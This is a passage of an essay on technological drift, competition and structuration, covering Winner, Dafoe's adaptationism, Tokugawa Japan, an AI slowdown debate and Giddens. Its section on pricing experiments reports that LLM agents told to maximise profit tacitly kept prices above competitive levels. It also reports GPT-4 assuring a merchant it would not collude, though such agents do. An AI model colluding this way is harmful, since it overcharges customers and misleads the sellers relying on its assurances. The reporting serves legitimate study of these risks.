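The game also leaves out households. Suppose half of the harm falls on them, so that each delegation takes only 0.025 from every firm and 2.5 from households in total. If all 100 firms delegate, each ends at 0.5, and the firms together gain 50 while households lose 250. The firms then have no reason to sign an agreement not to delegate, binding or not, so any effort to stop them would have to come from households, acting through a government. Real competition can also drive firms out of business, a risk the game omits and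 one that would make refusing to delegate even harder.

### Technological drift

People can also expect something to go wrong without knowing what. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, thought that modern societies routinely innovate with this expectation. He rejected the idea of a process moving towards an inevitable end, and suggested "technological drift" as a better name than determinism. Drift is change that results from accumulated unintended effects and does not follow a plan or a law.

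Winner's main case comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied Skolt Sámi reindeer herders (Winner called them Skolt Lapps) in the Sevettijärvi region of Finland. Until the 1960s they herded on skis and with dog sleds. A schoolteacher brought in the first snowmobile and used it for fishing trips. The herders soon saw that snowmobiles would let them do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact.

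The reindeer, previously tame, went wild, and after that only an organised group on snowmobiles could round them up. The herds shrank, possibly because the chase strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles and their upkeep also cost cash, which many families could raise only by selling animals, and some eventually left herding altogether. A highly egalitarian society became unequal "almost overnight". Those who coped well with the new economy bought washing machines, telephones and chain saws, while others became wage labourers or had no work, which was new in their culture.

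The Skolts chose the snowmobile because they wanted faster herding, and they got it, but in Winner's phrase "they never knew what hit them". He uses the case to distinguish choices in the proper sense from adaptive responses to conditions that a new order has brought about. The first herder to buy a snowmobile had a real choice, because skis still worked for herding tame reindeer. Once the animals had gone wild, a family on skis could no longer gather them. It had to buy a machine or give up herding, so its purchase was an adaptive response.

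Early buyers changed how the reindeer behaved, and this changed what skis were worth. That is the connection the constructivists could fairly demand, and it involves no mysterious force. In the furniture trade, prices would provide this connection instead of reindeer.

Winner also found the phrase "unintended consequences" too comfortable. He accepted that some effects of technology are surprises, but argued that people could have foreseen and limited many others, such as rising noise in cities. He called these effects "not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom contained anything to prevent them.

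Winner went further and argued that people expect, and count on, technology to do more than they ask of it. Someone who invests in a new machine hopes for benefits that nobody has yet imagined and accepts unknown harms in return. Each intention therefore contains a concealed "unintention". On this account, people who wanted to know all the results in advance would have to give up what they call progress. Winner called this "voluntary determinism" because people willingly submit to the drift as long as they avoid asking too early where it leads.

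Whether people partly chose a side effect they tolerated depends on what they knew and what they could have done. A mine owner who knows that the waste will kill the fish downstream and can afford to treat it, but doesn't, has chosen to let the fish die in exchange for lower costs. A society that funds a new technology but declines to pay for any study of its effects has chosen to run risks, but not the particular harm that followed. The ski-owning family with wild reindeer chose neither the risks nor the harm. It put up with the side effects because, if it had refused, it would have lost its living and the reindeer would still have been wild.

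Winner's wording hides these differences. He says that technology's surplus effects have become "part of our intentions". A few pages earlier, writing about badly built supertankers, he says that "we do not remember having been consulted". Both can be true only if "our" and "we" refer to different people. Aristotle Onassis, not the people whose beaches the oil reached, decided to build supertankers. When everyone is held responsible for an unintention, the few who could have acted on it receive less blame than they deserve.

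His argument about timing was more persuasive. Interest groups usually form around harms that their members have noticed. If a technology spreads quickly, the people it hurts may not realize they had a stake until the change has taken hold, when they can only ask for compensation. For example, the families who later lost their herds would probably have seen no reason to attend a meeting about snowmobiles when people first began buying them.

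### Sellers that keep prices high

The herders still drove their own machines. When firms delegate decisions to AI, the systems can respond to each other and may together produce a result that no one at any of the firms asked for. Economists have tested this with price setting.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues provided a model for later studies in 2020 with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Competing programs that sold similar goods consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a time, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Sceptics argued that few firms would want to use such programs because they need long and costly training and a competitor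 could easily exploit them.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, need no such training, so Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two simulated firms sold similar products for 300 rounds, and a separate agent set each firm's price. In every round, each agent received both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own firm's sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions made long-run profit the "TOP PRIORITY" and contained nothing about cooperating with the rival, avoiding price wars or the rival being a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

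Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, meaning that if both firms charged it, neither could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both produced prices above the competitive level. When the instructions reminded the agent that a lower price usually sells more, prices averaged about 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. When they instead repeated that the agent should protect profits, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to a monopolist's. A merchant could easily pick either wording without expecting it to matter.

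To find out why prices stayed up, the researchers went back to early rounds of the finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average, about 5% of the monopolist's margin over cost. The effect is small, but it shows that the written concern about price wars helped cause the high prices.

More capable models have not removed the problem. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, then two months old, with the instructions that had led to the higher prices. Over 21 runs the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly.

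They also imagined a cautious merchant who asks the chatbot whether it would lead him to collude with other sellers. When they put that question to GPT-4, it replied that it would not and that collusion was illegal. Several merchants could receive this assurance, use the model in good faith and still overcharge their customers together. They would not have foreseen this outcome, but a merchant who has read the experiment and keeps the same agent because profits are good has accepted it.

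The firms in the 100-firm game hurt themselves because they could not make a binding agreement, whereas the pricing agents get much of the benefit of an agreement without making one, at their customers' expense. Anyone who hopes that AI systems will solve firms' coordination problems should also consider how that coordination would affect people outside the group.

### Changing the set-up

The latest experiments show that the models do not always set these high prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a more competitive market, where the two products are identical and every customer buys the cheaper one. Most older pricing programs end up charging close to cost in such a market.

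One study compared two ways of using the same kind of model to set prices. In the first, the agent set a price every round after reading the full record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices. Two such agents kept prices high, and customers received only 15% of the gains from trade. In the second, the agent saw only a summary of its own results, and every 25 or 50 rounds it assigned probabilities to different prices. A program then used those probabilities to draw the price for each round. Prices fell close to the lowest level available, and customers received 95% of the gains.

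The two arrangements differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues also changed the features separately, in a market with slightly different products. Whether the agent issued a single price or a set of probabilities made little difference. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the full record with a summary each roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. They ran each version only five times and the runs varied widely, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

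However, hiding information does not reliably protect customers. In a market with one agent of each general type, the agent that could not see its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. It followed the other agent's price increases and took 71% of the profits over the last 100 rounds. Like all the reported mixed markets, this one was run only once, so it shows only that such an outcome is possible.

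Firms may have reason to adopt these agents even when the agents don't keep prices high. Over 2,000 rounds against four older kinds of pricing program, the agent that worked from summaries took 71–72% of the profits, mostly by adapting faster and charging less. A seller who sees that result will want such an agent, just as the firms in the game wanted to delegate. But the advantage depends on rivals adapting slowly. A program that could work out from its rival's price what every alternative price would have earned took 71% of the profits against a language-model agent over 300 rounds.

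Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether AI sellers still keep prices high when they differ from one another, as real sellers do. Their agents used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. Two agents instructed to maximise long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one agent pursued only short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less information about its competitor's past prices. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one still produced prices 21% above the competitive level, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

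The number of sellers also mattered, but its effect was not consistent across studies. In Keppo and colleagues' markets, the familiar remedy of adding competitors eventually worked. Three patient agents charged 36% above the competitive price, four charged 11% above it and five charged only 3% above it. Yet in one of the runs by Bichler and colleagues, four agents that saw each other's prices all settled at the highest price allowed. That was a single run, and the two studies used different products and models, so it is too early to say how many sellers are enough to keep prices competitive.

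Real sellers may also be less separate than they look. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses a market where both sellers rely on the same pre-trained model, so the model's built-in leaning towards high or low prices affects both at once. Two shopkeepers who have never met could be linked in this way if each bought the most popular software.

### From two sellers to a society

These markets support the limited claim that systems can together harm third parties even when people give each one an ordinary instruction, forbid nothing and plan nothing. Fish and colleagues could rule out a secret plan among the sellers because they chose the instructions and cut off every other channel of communication. Investigators of a real market can seldom rule out such a plan.

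It is much less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many real complications. New firms can't enter, customers can't organise a boycott and managers don't overrule prices. Keppo and colleagues note that firms began using language models for pricing too recently for there to be much public data. They mention Delta Air Lines, which has announced that generative AI helps to set some of its domestic fares, but the announcement doesn't show whether fares rose as a result.

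Older pricing software provides some limited evidence that the effect can occur outside a simulation. Keppo and colleagues cite research by Assad and co-authors on German petrol stations, which found that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing. This suggests that how one station's software affects its customers depends on what nearby stations have installed, so an owner who adopts it alone may see no harm.

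There is a larger gap between high prices and the furniture economy. The agents in the experiments only set prices in one market, and customers who pay too much keep their jobs, their votes and their ability to complain. The experiments did not test whether wages would shrink across an economy, or whether the people affected could reverse it. The researchers could easily bring prices down by changing what the agents saw, because they controlled both sellers. A shopkeeper controls only her own agent, and if she hides the rival's prices from it, she may lose profits to the rival.

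## How competition decides which choices last

If the shopkeeper keeps losing profits to her rival, she may have to close, and the rival may take over her premises and customers. The rival's way of using AI then spreads, even though the shopkeeper was never persuaded to adopt it. Dafoe thinks much of history has worked like this. His 2015 article calls this theory military-economic adaptationism and offers it as a mechanism for the large-scale patterns that constructivists had dismissed.

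The theory has three conditions. Groups must compete intensely for a long time, through trade or war. Technology must make new ways of organising work or society possible. And some of these must give an advantage to the groups that adopt them. When all three conditions hold, the groups with the advantage gain resources, and the others copy them or fall behind. The new arrangement therefore spreads whether or not people prefer it. Farming could have spread like this while making many people less healthy, because farmed land feeds more people than hunting grounds do, and a small band of hunters can rarely hold its land against a large village.

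The historian Lynn White wrote in 1962 that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through", a point he repeated to 80,000 Hours. *War and Technology* (2009), an essay from the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, is closer to White's view. It holds that technology does good or ill depending on what people choose to do with it. Dafoe could accept that about any one group. A kingdom may refuse to buy cannon, but it can't make that choice for its neighbour, and once the neighbour has cannon, refusing is riskier than it was before.

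People remain free to choose wherever their choice has little effect on who wins. Which side of the road a country drives on doesn't affect whether it wins wars, so countries can choose either, but no large economy does without motor vehicles.

Dafoe describes several levels of selection. Two friends can invent a new kind of art without asking anyone, but to spread it everywhere they need money and can't have too many powerful opponents. A whole way of living has to support itself and survive its neighbours. In the long run, even a society that wins all its wars will fail if it uses up the land and water it depends on.

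### A small advantage and a large one

A region can shift toward a new arrangement without anyone changing their mind. Suppose groups holding 10% of the region's resources adopt the arrangement, and groups holding the other 90% abstain. The adopters' resources grow by 3% a year and the abstainers' by 2%. After *t* years, the ratio of the adopters' resources to the abstainers' is (1/9) × (1.03/1.02)^*t*. The adopters catch up when (1.03/1.02)^*t* = 9, which takes about 225 years. If their resources grow by 10% a year instead, it takes about 29 years.

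The calculation assumes that growth rates stay fixed, no resources pass between the sides, and nobody agrees to limit the new arrangement. Changing any of these assumptions can greatly change the outcome.

| Adopters' growth, against 2% for abstainers | Change to the assumptions | When adopters hold half of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | none | after about 225 years |
| 3% | the advantage disappears after 50 years | never; they stop at about 15% |
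| 3% | 1% of the abstainers' resources pass to the adopters each year | after about 45 years |
| 10% | none | after about 29 years |
| 10% | adopters hand over about 6.5% of their resources each year | never; they stay at 10% |
| 10% | an agreement limits adoption to groups with 1% of resources | after about 61 years |

A small advantage has to last a very long time to matter. Over 225 years, a war, a new law or a different invention is almost certain to change the growth rates, but over 29 years the rates might well hold. Dafoe's theory is therefore most convincing where the advantage is large, and anyone who applies it to AI has to argue that AI's advantage will be large.

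If the adopters gain that yearly 1% by conquest, the process runs five times as fast. The figures would be the same if the 1% belonged to abstainers who admired the adopters and copied them. A historian who knows only how fast an arrangement spread therefore can't tell whether people feared it or liked it.

A tax can stop the adopters' share from growing, but 6.5% of everything they own each year is heavy, and someone must be strong enough to collect it. An agreement that leaves out even a few groups does little more than delay the outcome. In the last row, the groups outside the agreement start with a tenth as much as the original adopters but take only about twice as long to reach half, because their growth compounds.

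The abstainers in the first row still see their resources grow about 86-fold over 225 years at 2%, and lose only their share of the total. That could be enough for a monastery or a family farm, but not for an army, because the result of a battle depends on the two sides' relative strength. A falling share also hurts people who must bid against the adopters for something in fixed supply, such as land. Groups can therefore ignore some kinds of economic competition for generations, provided nobody uses the resulting wealth to invade them or buy their land.

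### Wind tunnels and missile gaps

Groups rarely wait to be conquered before they change. Dafoe explains this with the idea of vicarious selection, which he takes from a historian of aircraft design. Engineers test model wings in a wind tunnel so that they can reject bad designs without crashing aeroplanes and killing pilots. In the same way, a furniture maker can imagine losing customers to a cheaper rival and buy the AI system before any leave.

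People can come to value something for its own sake that they first did out of caution. A firm that cuts costs to survive hires managers who are good at cutting costs and promotes the most enthusiastic of them. Twenty years later, the managers may believe that a good firm pursues efficiency, and they would keep pursuing it even if every rival disappeared.

Researchers who study people closely seldom see competition at work. Dafoe points out that wars shape long-run history but are rare in daily life, so a researcher who interviews managers or officials will mostly hear about their beliefs. He concedes that one could equally well say that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness drives their behaviour.

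That concession creates a problem for his theory. Competition can explain why groups that face a threat adopt a technology, but a defender can also account for adoption by groups that face no threat by saying that they had internalised the competition. Because the theory fits both cases, it explains neither very well. To test it, researchers would need to find places where the threat fell and see what people did next. If the managers relaxed, they had been responding to competition, but if they carried on for decades to their own disadvantage, their beliefs were sustaining the behaviour without it.

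People can also anticipate competition that isn't there. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but the "missile gap" had already helped to justify a large American missile programme. Unlike an engineer with a wind tunnel, a government preparing for war has few chances to check its assumptions against reality.

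Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, asked whether Britain really plans its cities or housing with invasion in mind, given that it has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot and that the world now shares much more of a common culture, so selection at that level may be weaker. But he said that claims about falling behind an adversary can still persuade governments to reform. Such claims can persuade people even when they are false, as the supposed missile gap between the United States and the Soviet Union did.

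His second reply used a case from Thomas Hughes, a historian of energy systems. Britain long had many small, local electricity companies, which Hughes thought suited its tradition of local democracy. Dafoe says this arrangement survived until the Second World War, when its costs became excessive and Britain moved towards a national grid. But Parliament set up the body that built the grid in 1926, in peacetime, although power shortages in the First World War had helped make the case for it. The corrected story still fits a theory in which costs build up until people give way. However, Parliament ended the local system by a vote, and its members had time to argue about what should replace it.

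### Japan and the gun

Dafoe looked for a society that had gone against what competition seemed to demand, and his main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers from 1603 to 1868. In the interview he says the shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan "lost the technology". This lasted about 200 years. In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with four warships, two of them steamers, to demand that Japan open itself to trade. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. When they asked whether he would bring his ships again, he said he would bring more.

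Japan kept its guns, however. Enomoto explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) that the story that it gave them up comes mostly from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, and that Japanese historians have widely rejected it. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. After a rebellion in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his area, and the next lord gave them back. Weapons rules mainly governed who could carry swords in public, which distinguished warriors from everyone else.

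*Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) cites an estimate of perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 guns in the country throughout the period. Farmers used them to frighten boar and deer away from their crops, and lords displayed them in processions. Dafoe is right that the shogunate restricted production. In 1607 it made one town the only authorised centre of gunmaking, and it later paid the town's gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made anything. In Sakai, another centre, the number of gunsmiths fell from a peak of 82 to about 20 by 1715. Some lords evaded the restrictions. The lord of Sendai, for example, secretly sent craftspeople to learn the trade and set up a gun works that lasted until the nineteenth century, according to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism (MLIT).

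The Japanese nearly stopped improving their guns. By 1643 they knew of the flintlock, which lights its powder with a spark instead of a slow-burning cord, but it never spread. They still had plenty of guns by Perry's time, most based on sixteenth-century designs.

This corrected history fits Dafoe's theory better than the version he tells. The shoguns had ended the wars between Japan's regional lords and tried to prevent new ones. They made the lords travel regularly to Edo, now Tokyo, at great expense, and keep their wives and heirs there as hostages. Without wars, nobody had much reason to want a better gun. Dafoe would predict that result from the loss of his first condition, without supposing that a whole society rejected a useful machine. The lord of Sendai, who prepared for a war that might return, is a rather good example of vicarious selection.

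Other Japanese anticipated a threat from abroad. In 1825 the scholar Aizawa Seishisai argued that the country could resist foreign influence only by adopting foreign weapons. Fujita Tōko wanted to allow foreign trade for a time, so that Japan could modernise and avoid the fate of China, which Britain had defeated in 1842. Their warnings had little effect, partly because any domain that armed itself against foreigners could also use its weapons against the shogun. In its last years the shogunate had to let the domains rearm, and two of them, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the revolt that overthrew it.

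The new government, which ruled in the name of the Emperor Meiji, abolished the domains in 1871, began conscription in 1873, and from 1876 allowed only authorised people, such as soldiers and police, to carry swords. It modelled its navy on Britain's and its army first on France's and then on Prussia's, and Japan defeated Russia in 1905. The government could choose which foreign army to copy, but it could hardly have kept the old one.

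### Guns or governments

The same history also challenges Dafoe's second condition, that technology makes the new arrangements possible. In *Guns and Government*, Morillo (1995) used Japan to test a popular theory about Europe, that gunpowder led to large infantry armies, which in turn led to stronger states. In Europe, guns and governments developed together over centuries, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. In Japan, developed guns arrived in 1543, during what Morillo calls a "life-and-death competition" among regional lords. Guns played little part in warfare there for several decades, so if they were the cause, armies and governments should have changed well after 1543.

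Morillo concludes that governments grew stronger first and later found guns useful. Foot soldiers can hold off cavalry only if each man trusts his neighbours not to run, and that trust usually comes from drill. A ruler who wants drilled infantry must be strong enough to gather the men and rich enough to feed them while they train.

The 1543 date is less exact than Morillo's test requires. Galindo García notes that traders may have brought guns from Southeast Asia earlier, and that Japanese armies had used simpler handguns in the 1520s. Those weapons were scarce, though, so they probably didn't cause a general change in how lords governed.

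If Morillo is right, competition did shape Japan, but it initially favoured better administration, while armies fought with spears of a kind that had existed for centuries. Dafoe could reply that drill and tax collection are technologies too. That would preserve the theory, but if every useful way of organising people counts as technology, the theory is about competition in general and has little to do with machines. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into determinist explanations without noticing, and a reader who already expects guns to be the cause could easily overlook the role of drill.

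Japan is also a single case, which Dafoe chose because it is unusually clear. In most other cases, he says, people had already anticipated outside threats or copied societies they admired. Japan is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't show much about how often it does. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas collects examples of premodern societies whose technology developed in surprisingly different directions, and argues that there were more workable paths than people naively assume. Dafoe might answer that societies with little contact could differ because they weren't competing. He would find it harder to explain cases in which close rivals used very different technologies for centuries and neither suffered for it.

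### Who makes the competition

Critics of the theory can object that laws and beliefs create competition, so it is no more a force of nature than technology is. Firms compete on price because governments protect property, enforce contracts and forbid sabotage. Rulers can also stop a form of competition, as the Tokugawa shoguns did when they ended open warfare among lords whose families had fought for more than a century. If people can create and stop competition, blaming an outcome on it only shifts the question to whoever made the rules.

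Dafoe's reply depends on his levels of selection. A government can suspend competition among the groups it governs, but it still competes with groups outside its reach. The shoguns could restrain the lords by holding their families hostage, but they had no such power over Perry. As Dafoe puts it, Japan's choice could last only as long as Western countries chose not to force a different one on it.

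The United States therefore chose to force a change that Japan could not refuse, and its government could have kept Perry at home. But the Russian admiral Yevfimiy Putyatin reached Nagasaki with a squadron about six weeks after Perry arrived, also seeking trade. When several outsiders can each force a change, it can happen even if one of them holds back. Japan could have stayed closed only if all the naval powers had left it alone at the same time, and nobody could make them do that.

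The strength of competition also varies. Japan was surrounded by sea, and Wiblin suggests that a people on the Asian steppe could never have ignored their neighbours for as long as Japan did. A monopoly can run its offices as it likes for years, while a furniture maker with thin margins and large debts may be able to do so for only a few months.

These differences affect who can fairly say "we had no choice". A monopolist who says it is probably making an excuse. The indebted furniture maker may be telling the truth, but that would not excuse a minister who could have regulated the whole trade. Dafoe's theory supports the claim only for people who face all three conditions.

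### Rivals as a reason to hurry

AI developers and governments now talk openly about this kind of pressure. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that leading AI laboratories "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, agreed within hours, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps (Global Times, *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks*, 2026). Google's leaders also supported a coordinated slowdown, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

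American politicians refused, citing competition with China. According to Garekar, President Donald Trump sees AI leadership as a contest between the two countries and wants as little regulation as possible. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports his warning that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quotes both men from Reuters reports.

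Johnson also said that AI companies can regulate themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If competition is too fierce for a whole country to pause, a single company that restrains itself must be in an even weaker position. Amodei and Altman seem to have recognized this, since they asked for the leading companies to slow down together. Likewise, in the game with 100 firms, each firm would gain from a limit on all of them but lose by holding back alone.

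TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China called the appeal a "Cold War tactic". Global Times, a state-run newspaper, concluded that the companies' real aim was to preserve their dominance, and pointed out that they were still acquiring computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares to the public. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported that Chinese AI experts also rejected the idea and said that innovation should continue alongside safety measures.

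The companies' behaviour fits either explanation. A developer that wanted to slow down but feared being overtaken would keep buying chips until everyone had agreed to stop, and so would one that only wanted to hold its rivals back. The two would probably respond differently to an offer such as a limit that bound the leading companies first and gave the others time to catch up. A company that mainly feared the technology might accept that limit, but one that mainly wanted to stay ahead would not.

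There is good evidence that people cite rivals as a reason to go faster. The same evidence is weaker support for the claim that rivals leave them no alternative, because company heads and politicians benefit when others believe that claim. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Martin expects the industry's competing incentives to make a slowdown unlikely. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

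Whether a country can pause without losing its lead depends on how large the lead is. If it is six months ahead and stops for three, it will still be about three months ahead, provided its rival keeps the same pace. If it is only one month ahead, it will fall behind. Governments have to estimate the gap from what a rival publishes and what their spies can discover, and officials who are unsure will be tempted to assume that it is small. If both governments do this, each may speed up in response to a threat that the other doesn't yet pose, and in doing so become a threat to the other.

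## How people sustain the structures that constrain them

When two governments each speed up because of the other, they sustain a race that neither set out to start. People sustain calmer arrangements, such as the working week, wages and the languages they speak, in a similar way. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens developed a general theory of how they do this, which he called structuration.

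Giddens thought some sociologists treated people as if social forces pushed them around without their understanding it, while others treated society as something people could mould as they liked. He proposed studying the practices people repeat from day to day. One of his examples is speaking English, which helps to sustain the language.

### What a speaker does

In Giddens's theory, a dinner guest who asks her neighbour to pass the salt is an agent because she could have done something else, such as reaching across the table, and because her request made a difference. Agency depends on this capability, and people also do things they don't intend. In another of his examples, someone switches on a light and unknowingly alerts a prowler, who runs into a policeman and spends a year in jail. Giddens would say that this person switched on the light and probably alerted the prowler, but didn't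 put him in jail, because too much depended on what others did next. He adds that in most of life, people control only what happens close to them.

He also insists that people who "have no choice" are still acting. A newcomer to an English-speaking town may have to learn English to find work. Learning it is still an action, unlike a reflexive blink, because the newcomer understands the situation and has a reason for wanting the job. People stop being agents only when they can no longer make any difference at all.

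Giddens defines structure as rules and resources. The rules are mostly procedures that people know how to apply in new situations, whether or not they can state them. English speakers say "a big red bus" rather than "a red big bus", for example, but few could explain the rule for ordering adjectives. Giddens calls this kind of knowledge practical consciousness, and thinks most of what people know about social life takes this form. Resources are sources of power. Some give authority over people, as when a teacher can mark down an essay, and others give control over material things, such as a publisher's printing presses.

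Grammar restricts the guest, who can't put her words in any order she likes. It also enables her, because without an order that her neighbour shares she couldn't ask for the salt. And by speaking she helps to keep that grammar in use. Giddens calls this the duality of structure: people act by means of structures, and their actions reproduce those structures. The reproduction works as a loop:

1. The guest speaks English because her neighbour will understand it.
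2. A child at the table hears her, along with thousands of other speakers, and learns how English works.
3. The child grows up speaking English, as do most other children in the town.
4. English therefore remains the most useful language for the guest to speak.

A woman who asks for the salt in English wants only the salt, but she also unintentionally helps keep the language alive. Her next request depends on a town full of English speakers, a condition she never thinks about. In Giddens's terms, unintended consequences have become unacknowledged conditions of later action. Researchers studying such a loop have to explain how a practice keeps going, sometimes for centuries. Giddens treats segregation of the kind Schelling modelled, which he describes as "everyone's doing and no one's", as a separate case, in which researchers explain how a large number of individual moves produced one final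 pattern.

Habit helps sustain the structures that constrain people. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to question ordinary remarks in conversation. When a woman mentioned having had a flat tyre, a student asked what she meant, and she was stunned, then hostile. Giddens takes such experiments as evidence that small conventions bind people more tightly than they appear to, because predictable conversation makes people feel secure.

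Blunden (2016), in *Anthony Giddens on Structuration*, agrees with Giddens that people know a great deal about what they are doing, but objects that Giddens doesn't explain how a practice becomes a routine, or how people change routines they supposedly need for their sense of security. Competition can fill only part of this gap. A furniture maker may start using AI because it fears a rival, and still use it years later because nobody in the office remembers doing the work any other way.

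### Systems without purposes

Giddens refuses to explain a practice by saying that society needs it. He is responding to Merton, who had argued that a seemingly irrational ceremony may make sense because it brings a scattered group together. Giddens replies that a group's needing a ceremony to survive doesn't explain why anyone holds one. English would die out if adults stopped speaking it to children, but parents don't talk to their babies to preserve English. A social need explains what people do only when they know about it and act on it, as campaigners for Welsh did when they opened Welsh-language nurseries.

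This objection applies equally to the claim that the economy will automate itself and to the reassuring claim that firms will always employ people because the economy needs customers with wages. That need will not keep anyone in work unless employers, voters or legislators act on it. Giddens's argument leaves room for selection by competition, which can spread a practice without anyone intending it, although he disliked evolutionary theories of society.

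Some people try to direct the structures they help sustain. Education ministries and dictionary publishers, for example, try to regulate English. In August 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt ordered the US government's printers to adopt 300 simplified spellings, such as "thru" for "through". He gave up in December, after the House of Representatives objected. Giddens wrote that human history is "created by intentional activities but is not an intended project", and that people keep trying, without success, to direct it.

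### Power from below

A call centre might give its staff a script in polite, formal English and record their calls to check that they follow it. The managers have much more power than the staff but depend on them to do the talking. An employee who resents the script can read it in a voice that puts customers off. Another may abandon it to calm an angry caller, and so show the managers that it needs changing.

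Giddens argues that whenever people depend on subordinates, the subordinates have some means of influencing them. He calls this the dialectic of control. He concedes that some subordinates can use these means much more than others. An employee who is the only one able to handle complicated claims, for example, can ask for far more than one the firm could replace within days.

Giddens uses "control" to mean the ability to influence the circumstances in which other people act. In this sense the managers, staff and customers all have some control over how the call centre works, though quite possibly none of them directs it. People who fear losing control to AI usually mean something stronger, so pointing out that everyone still has some influence will not reassure them.

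### Software that changed its users

In *The Duality of Technology*, Wanda Orlikowski (1992) extended Giddens's theory to technology, which he had not dealt with explicitly. She argued that people make technologies and then work within them, much as they do with grammar. Designers build rules about how to do a job into a technology. Users who follow those rules reinforce their organisation's way of working, usually without noticing, while users who depart from them may change it.

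She also suggests why scholars disagree about determinism. Organisations often use technology that another organisation designed. Researchers who visit the designers see people shaping a machine, while those who visit the users see a finished machine shaping people's work. This adds to Misa's explanation, which was about the scale of a study.

The separation can be dangerous when users don't know what the designers assumed. Orlikowski retells the case of a water tunnel that engineers designed in the 1970s for Lancashire, England. They forecast that demand would grow and the pumps would run continuously. Demand didn't grow, and the operators, who didn't know that the tunnel's safety depended on this forecast, left the system idle for weeks at a time. A large void formed in the tunnel, methane collected there, and in 1984 an explosion killed 16 people.

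Her main evidence comes from eight months in a large software consultancy, which she calls Beta Corporation. She followed five projects and conducted 120 formal interviews. Beta employed more than 13,000 consultants, most of whom built software for individual clients. Its managers wanted shorter projects, smaller teams and less dependence on any one consultant's knowledge, so they had technical specialists write programs that automated parts of the work.

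In the early 1960s, Beta's consultants worked by trial and error. As the firm grew, managers compiled a manual that laid out each stage of a project, but consultants often relied on their own judgement instead. The specialists still based the new programs on the manual. Consultants had easily ignored the rules on paper, but found them much harder to ignore once they were built into the software.

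Consultants had previously arranged each computer screen by hand, which was slow and tedious. Now they typed in the items it should contain and a program laid them out. This saved a lot of time, but the program offered only a limited range of layouts. When clients wanted something else, consultants told them that the tools would work only one way. They didn't mention that they could still design a screen by hand, because working by hand would have upset their schedules and might have got them reprimanded.

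Orlikowski concludes that people can create the appearance that technology leaves them no choice. Beta's software did leave its consultants a choice, but one with a Friday deadline might have sincerely said, "We had no choice." An outsider checking this claim would have had to ask about the deadline as well as the software.

On one project, consultants who found the programs too restrictive secretly bypassed them for about a month. There was a row when this came out, and the consultants were told they weren't team players. But they persuaded their project managers that the programs were too rigid, and technical specialists altered the programs. The managers could reprimand these consultants, but they also needed them to finish the project.

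Orlikowski expected such rebellions to become rarer. The consultants who could imagine working differently had usually studied computer science or built software before the programs arrived. New recruits were learning only to use the programs, and she thought they would acquire a "trained incapacity" to work any other way. One senior consultant said the tools had already "stopped me thinking about other ways of doing things".

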